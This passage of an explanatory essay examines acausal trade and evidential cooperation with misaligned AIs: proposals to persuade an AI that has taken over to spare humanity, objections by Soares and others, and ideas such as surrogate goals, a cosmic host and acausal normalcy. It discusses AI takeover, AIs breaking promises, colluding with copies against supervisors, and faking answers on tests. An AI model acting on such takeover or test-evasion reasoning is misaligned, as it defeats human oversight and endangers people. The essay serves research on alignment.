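He imagines that humanity builds aligned superintelligence, settles a large part of the universe, and then simulates many societies that are about to build AI. The simulations are good enough that a young AI can't tell them from reality. If a misaligned AI takes over in one of them, its simulators will give it ten planets in the real universe if it meets two conditions. It has to leave the people alone, and before it becomes smart enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, it has to modify itself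 so that it will never harm them. An AI that harms them gets at best a server to run on.

A misaligned AI that really has taken over a planet must then choose whether to spare its makers. If it thinks it is more likely than not to be in a simulation, sparing them gives it a good chance of getting ten planets at the risk of losing one. An AI that only wants to survive, or to finish some limited task, would be even easier to persuade. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to an AI aligned with its makers, and give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared them.

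This differs from ECL because the reward depends on what the AI does. A successful civilization checks how the AI behaves and rewards it accordingly, so it doesn't have to hope that its own generosity correlates with the AI's. The AI has to predict that someone will provide that reward.

The number ratio *R* now affects the price directly. Suppose the two groups hold equal resources per civilization, and each successful civilization spends a share *s* of its resources on such payments. There are (1 − *p*)/*p* successful civilizations per takeover, so together they can offer each AI

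*s* × (1 − *p*) / *p* = *s* / *R*

Whether that is enough depends on how much an AI would give up by sparing its makers. A civilization with 100,000 galaxies of 100 billion stars each has 10¹⁶ stars, so one planetary system is about one part in 10¹⁶ of what it has. But an AI might also lose time if it couldn't turn its makers' planet into a factory for space probes. Matolcsi estimates that with a year's delay, the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach, because galaxies move out of range and rivals may be expanding too. The table assumes that *s* is 1%.

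| Takeover share *p* | Offer to each AI, as a share of a civilization's resources | Compared with the cost of one planetary system | Compared with the cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 100 trillion times | 1 million times |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1 trillion times | 10,000 times |
| 99.9999% | 0.000001% | 100 million times | about equal |

At a budget of 1%, the number of AI-run civilizations hardly matters unless survival is extraordinarily rare. But Matolcsi has in mind a much smaller budget, around one part in ten million, which would allow a year's delay only if *R* were below 10, meaning a takeover share *p* below about 91%. So whether *p* is 80% or 99% could decide whether this modest version works, unless the AI was going to wait a year anyway. Matolcsi thinks it might wait, since a careful AI would want to solve its own alignment problem before launching probes it could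 lose control of.

An AI that is unsure of *p* would average the offer over the possible values. In the earlier example, there is a 20% chance that alignment is so hard that 99% of species fail, and otherwise only 1% fail. An AI that has taken control should be about 96% sure that it is in the hard case, where the offer is only about 0.01%. In the easy case, 99 successful civilizations would contribute for each takeover, so the offer would be 99%. The AI's expected offer is therefore almost 4%, nearly all of it from the small chance that it is in the easy case. If it first worked out how hard alignment is, it could lose that part of the offer.

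### Soares's objections

Nate Soares had already argued that decision theory won't persuade a misaligned AI to give us nice things, and he debated the proposal with Matolcsi and others in the comments on the post. His most important objection is that success may be much rarer than our uncertainty suggests. Even if we give humanity a 20% chance of aligning its AI, it may not succeed in 20% of the branches of the quantum multiverse, because the outcome may already be nearly settled in a direction we don't know. Soares calculated that if humanity were 75 quantum coincidences away from success, each with a 50% chance, the surviving branches would make up only one part in 2⁷⁵. Even if those branches offered everything they had, they would struggle to obtain a single star for the others.

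Matolcsi replied that this doesn't fit well with working on AI safety. Tiny quantum events can determine who is born, or whether someone is ill for a week. If such events changed the chance of success by less than one part in 2⁷⁵, one person's work could hardly make a difference, and Soares would do better to work on malaria. Ryan Greenblatt similarly calculated that if a takeover would be even one ten-billionth more likely without Soares, then changing a few quantum events decades ago could change the odds by vastly more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares answered that he had meant the number as the point at which survivors have too little to trade for a star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. He also said that he works for the sake of the worlds whose fate isn't yet settled.

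Both men could be right about different groups of civilizations that might trade for our survival. The closest copies of us are the most likely to care about us in particular, but also the most likely to have failed for the same reasons. Civilizations that split off from ours long ago, or that evolved elsewhere, are more likely to include survivors, but they have many more doomed species to choose between. Greenblatt, who looks to this wider group, guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and thought that even a thousandth would probably be enough to prevent the worst slaughter. Soares doubted that such an insurance pool would work well, because its members' failures are probably correlated and the premiums would be high.

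Survivors might have to compete with other AIs' offers. Soares suggested that a misaligned AI elsewhere might offer to turn two planets into paperclips if a paperclip-loving AI turned one planet into staples. The paperclip-lover would then give up two planets' worth of paperclips by leaving its makers one planet. Survivors would still need to offer only a little over two planets, and at *p* = 99% a 1% budget would cover about a trillion. Matolcsi also thought that AIs with linear goals would find it hard to outbid people who would give up many planets to save one.

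A related worry is that every AI wants something different, so survivors can't be sure whether to offer the AI that destroyed a given species paperclips or gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that they can learn how common each goal is by simulating how such AIs come about, then divide what they offer in the same proportions. If 99 takeovers produced 99 different goals, one survivor could spend a 99th of its budget on each. Each AI would then get as much as if they all wanted the same thing.

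Another commenter argued that the simulations add nothing. A victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its earlier self that it is free to do as it likes, and it would have far more resources for this if AIs usually win. On this view, an AI's concessions depend only on humanity's chance of success and on how much humanity would then give it. Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that only maximizes expected value. Such an AI would value one simulation with a prize of ten million planets as much as a million simulations with ten planets each. He would still run many, in case the first AI to take over doesn't reason this way and cares about how likely it is to be in a simulation.

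An AI has reason to cooperate only if it expects the survivors to keep their side of the deal. People who are safe a million years from now may no longer fear extinction, and may prefer to keep their planets for themselves. One commenter compared a promise made today to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honor such a vow if it concerned a hundred-millionth of his money. Not everyone would have to contribute, because if the people now alive divided the universe equally, about 80 of them could provide one part in 100 million of it with their shares. If a young AI thought there was only a 50% chance of the survivors keeping the promise, they could offer more to compensate.

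The AI might also break the deal. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a promise, because nobody could punish it for breaking one. Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem by having the AI change its own goals while it still thinks someone may be watching. That is harder than making a promise, and he admits that an AI might have to more or less solve alignment before it could guarantee what its successors would do.

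Some AIs might not care about the offer. An AI could be good enough at deception to take over a planet and still refuse to give up anything real for hypothetical simulators, as many shrewd politicians would. Matolcsi thinks this unlikely but can't rule it out. Other AIs might want things so terrible that no decent civilization would provide them, although he hopes that negotiation could often find something acceptable. Even an AI that accepted the offer might kill billions of people during the takeover, if speed mattered more to it than the part of the reward it would lose by killing them.

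Soares had claimed that survivors could never work out which AIs exist in the multiverse, and would waste most of the resources they offered on AIs that don't. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he agreed that this argument was wrong, because an advanced civilization could wait until an evolved species in its own region was about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that AI as its sample. But he thought the proposal then amounted to selling the species to nearby aliens, who could just as well reveal themselves and buy it openly. He conceded that the share of these aliens who would be keeping their side of a bargain is "not vanishingly small", but others would be acting on a whim, so he expects that whatever future they gave us would probably be weird rather than nice.

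## What would change in practice if AI-led civilizations were included?

If our choices are evidence about what distant misaligned AIs choose, we have some reason to promote what those AIs value. A misaligned AI that took over on Earth might promote some of the same things. A takeover would then be slightly less bad than it seemed, and work to prevent one would be slightly less valuable.

Finnveden thinks this is unlikely to cut the value of alignment work by as much as half, partly because we may not resemble distant AIs closely enough to have any acausal influence on them. Even if we do, he would be surprised if we had reason to give a random AI's values more than half the weight of our own. If a future guided by our values is worth 1 to us and a future run by a misaligned AI is worth *w*, preventing a takeover is worth 1 − *w*, which is at least a half as long as *w* is no more than a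 half.

He also points out that the argument applies only if the AI that takes over is sympathetic to ECL and has universe-wide values. Misaligned AIs might have neither trait by default. If a fifth of the AIs that could take over on Earth had both traits, and we valued a future run by one of them half as much as our own, the average *w* would be 10%. Preventing a takeover would then keep 90% of its value.

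Finally, preventing human extinction from causes other than AI also loses value. This is the main alternative to alignment work for people who care mostly about the long-term future. If humanity died out, other civilizations would claim some of the space it would have settled, and ECL gives us more reason to care about their values. The table combines the 10% above with Finnveden's earlier estimates. On these estimates, other civilizations would claim 64% of the space, and we would value their use of it at 18% of our own without ECL and 45% with it.

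| | Without ECL | With ECL |
|---|---|---|
| Value of preventing an AI takeover | 1 | 0.90 |
| Value of preventing extinction from other causes | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| First row divided by second | 1.13 | 1.26 |

In this example, alignment work loses a tenth of its value but becomes more important relative to the alternative. The table assumes that civilizations with evolved values would claim all of the space. If AI-run civilizations claimed half of it, the ratio would rise only from 1.06 to 1.09.

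On these numbers, extinction is also less bad than an AI takeover, because an AI that expands occupies space that others could have used. Finnveden describes a civilization that shifts its efforts, lowering its risk of AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points but raising its risk of extinction from other causes by 0.1001 points. Its total risk rises slightly, but the shift is still worthwhile if leaving the space empty instead of under an AI's control is worth more than about a thousandth of what the civilization loses by going extinct. With the numbers in the table, it is worth about a quarter of that loss.

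Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, report a rough comparison from the researcher Paul Christiano's emails. (Nguyen is the "Chi" of Chi and Aldred, and this list of objections and answers accompanies their explainer.) Christiano guessed that working out what ECL recommends, and then building a suitable kind of AI, might be 20% as good as building an aligned one. He added that the true figure could well be close to 0% or 100%, and later that 20% seemed too low. His guess is about an AI that people design with ECL in mind, so a typical misaligned AI would presumably be worth less.

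### Shaping an AI that escapes control

If we have reason to care about what distant AIs value, we might try to influence what kind of misaligned AI humanity builds if alignment fails. Finnveden's list of projects for Forethought gives two ways to do this. Developers could bring the AI's values closer to those of distant AIs sympathetic to ECL, or make it more competent by those AIs' standards.

Finnveden calls this topic "very gnarly" and says it is hard to tell which changes would help and which would harm. One reason is that nobody knows what goals distant AIs have. If alignment failures produce thousands of unrelated goals, moving our AI closer to one of them would not move it closer to the others.

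Promoting competence is more dangerous, because an AI that is better at achieving its goals is probably also better at taking control. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20%, and we value a future run by the resulting AI 5% as much as our own. A change that makes such an AI 20% more successful by distant AIs' standards raises that 5% to 6%, for an expected gain of 0.2% of the value of our own future. If the same change raised the chance of a takeover by just 0.22 percentage points, it would do more harm than good.

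Even sympathy for ECL could cause problems, because an AI that cooperates with distant civilizations on ECL grounds might also cooperate with copies of itself against the people supervising them.

### Making AI easier to deal with

Making AI more cooperative toward other value systems is a less contested aim, because it doesn't require us to know what distant AIs want. Almost any agent would rather deal with an AI that isn't spiteful, meaning one that doesn't want to frustrate others as an end in itself. Human sadism shows that spiteful preferences can arise, and Finnveden thinks they may be more likely in an AI trained only on games where one side's gain is the other's loss. He would also like AIs to have "porous" values, which leave some room for what others want.

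Another helpful trait is diminishing returns to resources. Bostrom (2024) observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with similar preferences would have less reason to risk a war to gain everything.

These traits could also help here on Earth. Finnveden imagines a period in which misaligned AIs have escaped human control and have a credible chance of taking over, but humanity could still fight back. Both sides might do better by compromising, and a spiteful AI would be less likely to agree to that. So there is a case for this work even if we have no influence on any distant AI.

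Including AI-run civilizations would strengthen the case for such work, but it's unclear by how much. Finnveden estimates that ECL makes the work 1.5 to 10 times as important when only evolved civilizations are counted, and he thinks adding AIs would at most double the result. He deliberately doesn't estimate how important the work was before considering ECL. If it was worth a thousandth as much as alignment work, the maximum 20-fold increase would make it worth only 2% as much. If it was worth a tenth as much, the same increase would make it worth twice as much as alignment work.

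In a conversation that Nguyen and Aldred report, Oesterheld describes the size of the effect differently. He thinks that if everyone in a position like his acted on ECL, it would be about as good for his values as if none of them did but those who share his values had 1.5 to 5 times their actual resources. Like Finnveden's multiplier, this estimate doesn't determine how to divide effort between cooperation and alignment.

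Nguyen and Aldred want people to try hard to make powerful AI engage in ECL, whether or not it is aligned. They argue that by trying, humanity joins the civilizations that genuinely attempt this. Some of those will fail, but the ones that succeed will benefit the values of the whole group, including those that failed. The attempt has to be genuine, because under EDT a half-hearted effort would be evidence that other civilizations are making half-hearted efforts too. They acknowledge that the work could reduce the chance of solving alignment. If DiGiovanni is right that ECL can't guide humans or early AIs, the work would have little benefit to offset that risk.

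It is also unclear whether anyone can give an AI these traits without being able to align it. Finnveden hopes so, because some traits may be much simpler than others. For example, training might rarely produce corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, while some training methods might often produce AIs that lack spite. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* also suggests that some morally desirable properties may be about as easy to train as obedience.

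He proposes studying how training data, prompts and training methods affect a model's "personality". For example, researchers could give a model dilemmas in which niceness, cooperativeness and integrity would lead to different actions, then see which traits go together. The main obstacle is that good behavior has to carry over to situations where humans have lost control, which researchers can't easily recreate. Training an AI on situations they can create may improve its behavior only superficially, and only in those situations. As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one with the best traits, though the models might detect the purpose of the tests and fake their answers.

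Another approach is to limit the damage when bargaining fails. An AI could adopt a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that hardly affects its ordinary behavior but gives extortionists something else to threaten. Suppose the AI comes to care about keeping a certain worthless rock intact. An extortionist might then threaten the rock instead of a city, so less would be lost if the AI refused to give in. This works only if the AI really cares about the rock and the extortionist believes that it will go on caring. Finnveden suggests testing surrogate goals in current language models, including whether a model would try to keep such a goal when designing its successor.

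He expects all of these backup plans to be significantly worse than building AI that is aligned and corrigible.

### What can wait

Later decision-makers will be better placed to act on ECL. They will know much more about which value systems exist elsewhere, and they will decide how to use vast resources, while we can mostly decide only who makes those decisions. Finnveden would therefore leave to later decision-makers most questions about what humanity should eventually do. Nguyen and Aldred would also leave the details until later, including which agents we can cooperate with. For now, Nguyen and Aldred favor actions that help many kinds of agents without giving up much of what we want.

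But there may be no suitable decision-makers to leave the questions to. Nguyen and Aldred give three ways this could happen:

- humanity builds a misaligned AI;
- the people who control an obedient AI don't want it to consider ECL;
- an AI shares our values but makes serious mistakes when it reasons about something as unfamiliar as ECL.

They note that acting early matters most if what we do now affects the conclusions that future people and AIs reach. We lose little by waiting if all competent reasoners eventually agree about decision theory. Otherwise, an early push could have lasting effects, but it might also be in the wrong direction.

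Some mistakes could be irreversible even if competent people remain in charge. An AI might commit to a tough bargaining position before others do, hoping they will have to give way. If several agents race to do this, they could all end up worse off. Finnveden thinks ECL might discourage premature commitments, since they are uncooperative, but he also warns that careless thinking about these subjects could increase the danger. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until both the systems and we are more competent.

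Waiting can also change people's motives. Finnveden notes that we could lose acausal influence by learning too much. Bostrom makes the related point that people who don't yet know how powerful they will be have a selfish reason to favor rules that protect the weak. If our successors learn that they are among the strong, they lose that reason. A better-informed civilization might therefore be less willing to cooperate, even though it would be a better judge of what cooperation requires.

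Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, thinks we are unlikely to solve it well enough, in the time available, to let an AI rely on a theory chosen by humans for something as consequential as ECL. In a comment on Nguyen and Aldred's answers, he points to the number of open problems and the slow progress on them. He would rather make the AI philosophically competent and have it work out decision theory for itself before it makes such decisions.

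Nguyen agrees with much of this and is not excited about any existing idea for intervening. But Nguyen worries that an AI's eventual views might depend on accidents of its training, and proposes measuring how its views on decision theory change under different conditions and whether it gets better at decision theory as fast as it improves at other things. It may also be possible to be confident about what an AI should do in a particular problem without being confident in any complete theory. Dai's plan could include both suggestions.

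Their approaches differ more when alignment fails. A philosophically competent misaligned AI would use its conclusions for its own ends, so Nguyen would also try to give it traits such as diminishing returns, which might make it more interested in cooperating. It might also help to tell an AI about ECL early, before it does something that weakens the link between its decisions and those of others. Nguyen allows that such links may not work this way, or that the weakening may be negligible.

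One kind of deal might require action before anyone knows how alignment will turn out. Species that haven't yet built advanced AI could, in effect, form an insurance pool in which those that succeed at alignment promote the values of those that fail. Soares and Greenblatt debated a similar pool, in which the survivors would compensate AIs for sparing the species that failed. Nguyen isn't sure whether humanity would need to commit now, because a species that succeeded might still follow the policy it would have wanted to adopt beforehand.

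### Reasons that don't depend on the count

Some arguments for taking AI-run civilizations into account would apply even if very few existed. Forethought describes one such argument from Christiano, who proposes that we could simulate AIs deciding whether to hand power to an alien intelligence they have designed, and give power to those that behave cooperatively. Their situation would resemble ours, so the Golden Rule might apply to them. We might also be in such a simulation ourselves, and cooperating could then earn us a reward. Finnveden thinks the argument may have some merit but finds it "incredibly complicated".

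Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or group of entities with the most influence over the cosmos as a whole. Its members might include galaxy-wide civilizations, advanced AIs, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways one could exist. For example, the universe could be large enough to contain very advanced civilizations, or we could be living in a simulation. None of this requires AI-run civilizations to be common.

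The host might also have norms, either because advanced minds tend to develop similar values or because its members have found ways to coordinate. Bostrom argues that we would have reason to respect such norms, and to build AI that respects them. His argument is partly prudential, since the host may be able to affect things we care about, and partly moral. If everyone else in a train compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. And if there are objective moral truths, much more capable minds are probably better at finding them.

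He thinks civilizations might have unequal influence over the norms, depending on their population, how much energy or computation they control, or how early they arose. He thinks we shouldn't pick the rule we find fairest and insist on it. The ratio of AI-run to evolved civilizations might affect what the norms are, but we wouldn't need to know the ratio to have a reason to cooperate.

Bostrom's view implies that even a host made up mostly of misaligned AIs might want us to align ours. If alignment failures produce AIs with many different goals that each want a lot of resources, another failure would give the existing AIs another competitor. An aligned AI might be a better neighbor because human values are easier to satisfy. The host would be more likely to favor failure if almost all failures led to the same goal, because a new misaligned AI would then want what most of the host already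 wanted.

He also thinks the host may dislike delays that significantly raise the chance that we never build superintelligence. A leading developer that pauses for six months to check its safety measures creates little risk of that, because competitors will eventually catch up. A worldwide ban on running advanced models could create more, because the institutions enforcing it might extend it indefinitely.

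The main objection is that a host could exist without norms that apply to us or that we can discover. Bostrom accepts that its members might be in conflict or might ignore each other. People can learn the rules in his everyday examples by asking, but we can only guess what the host wants, and our guesses may reflect our own preferences. It is also unclear why power alone would give the host moral authority. If its members had become powerful by destroying their makers, we might have a prudential reason to obey them but little moral reason.

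In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a similar view, called "acausal normalcy", that doesn't need anyone powerful to set the rules. He thinks it would be more efficient for each civilization to work out which norms almost everyone could accept, and then follow them. He considers it a mistake to focus on deals between pairs of distant civilizations that simulate each other. He also thinks human moral philosophers have long been working out such norms in roughly this way.

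This may seem circular, since whether I should accept a norm depends on whether you would, and your answer depends on mine. Critch argues that a result in logic called Payor's lemma shows how such reasoning can come to an end. Let *x* be "everyone follows the norm", and write ☐*x* for "there is a proof of *x*". Suppose it is provable that agents behave as follows: if there is a proof that ☐*x* would guarantee *x*, then they all follow the norm. In symbols, this is ☐(☐*x* → *x*) → *x*. Then:

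1. If *x* is true, then "☐*x* → *x*" is true as well. So a proof of *x* can be turned into a proof of "☐*x* → *x*".
2. By the supposition, a proof of "☐*x* → *x*" leads everyone to follow the norm. So ☐*x* → *x*.
3. The first two steps prove that ☐*x* → *x*, so ☐(☐*x* → *x*) is true.
4. By the supposition again, *x* is true, and everyone follows the norm.

Civilizations don't have to simulate each other to identify norms they are likely to share. Critch suggests that norms about respecting boundaries are especially likely to be widespread, because every living thing and every society needs some separation between its inside and its outside. On a cosmic scale, such a norm might require a civilization to get some form of consent from us before visiting Earth or filling our region with copies of itself.

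He doesn't think this solves AI safety. He strongly suspects that AIs won't automatically discover and obey such norms, just as humans often treat each other badly despite having moral rules. He also doesn't think the norms would require a species to accept its own extinction, since most species want to survive and would not agree to such a rule. In practice, he thinks these considerations mostly support ordinary values such as honesty and nonviolence, so a takeover by a misaligned AI would still be something to prevent.

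The argument's biggest weakness is that the proof works for any *x*. It shows that agents who are disposed to cooperate on a norm can do so without an endless regress, but it doesn't show that distant civilizations have this disposition or that they would choose norms we like. If they were disposed to follow "the strong take what they want", the same four steps would prove that everyone follows that norm. A weak civilization also has much more to gain from a rule about consent than an AI that controls a million galaxies and expects never to meet an equal, so the AI may have little reason to accept one.
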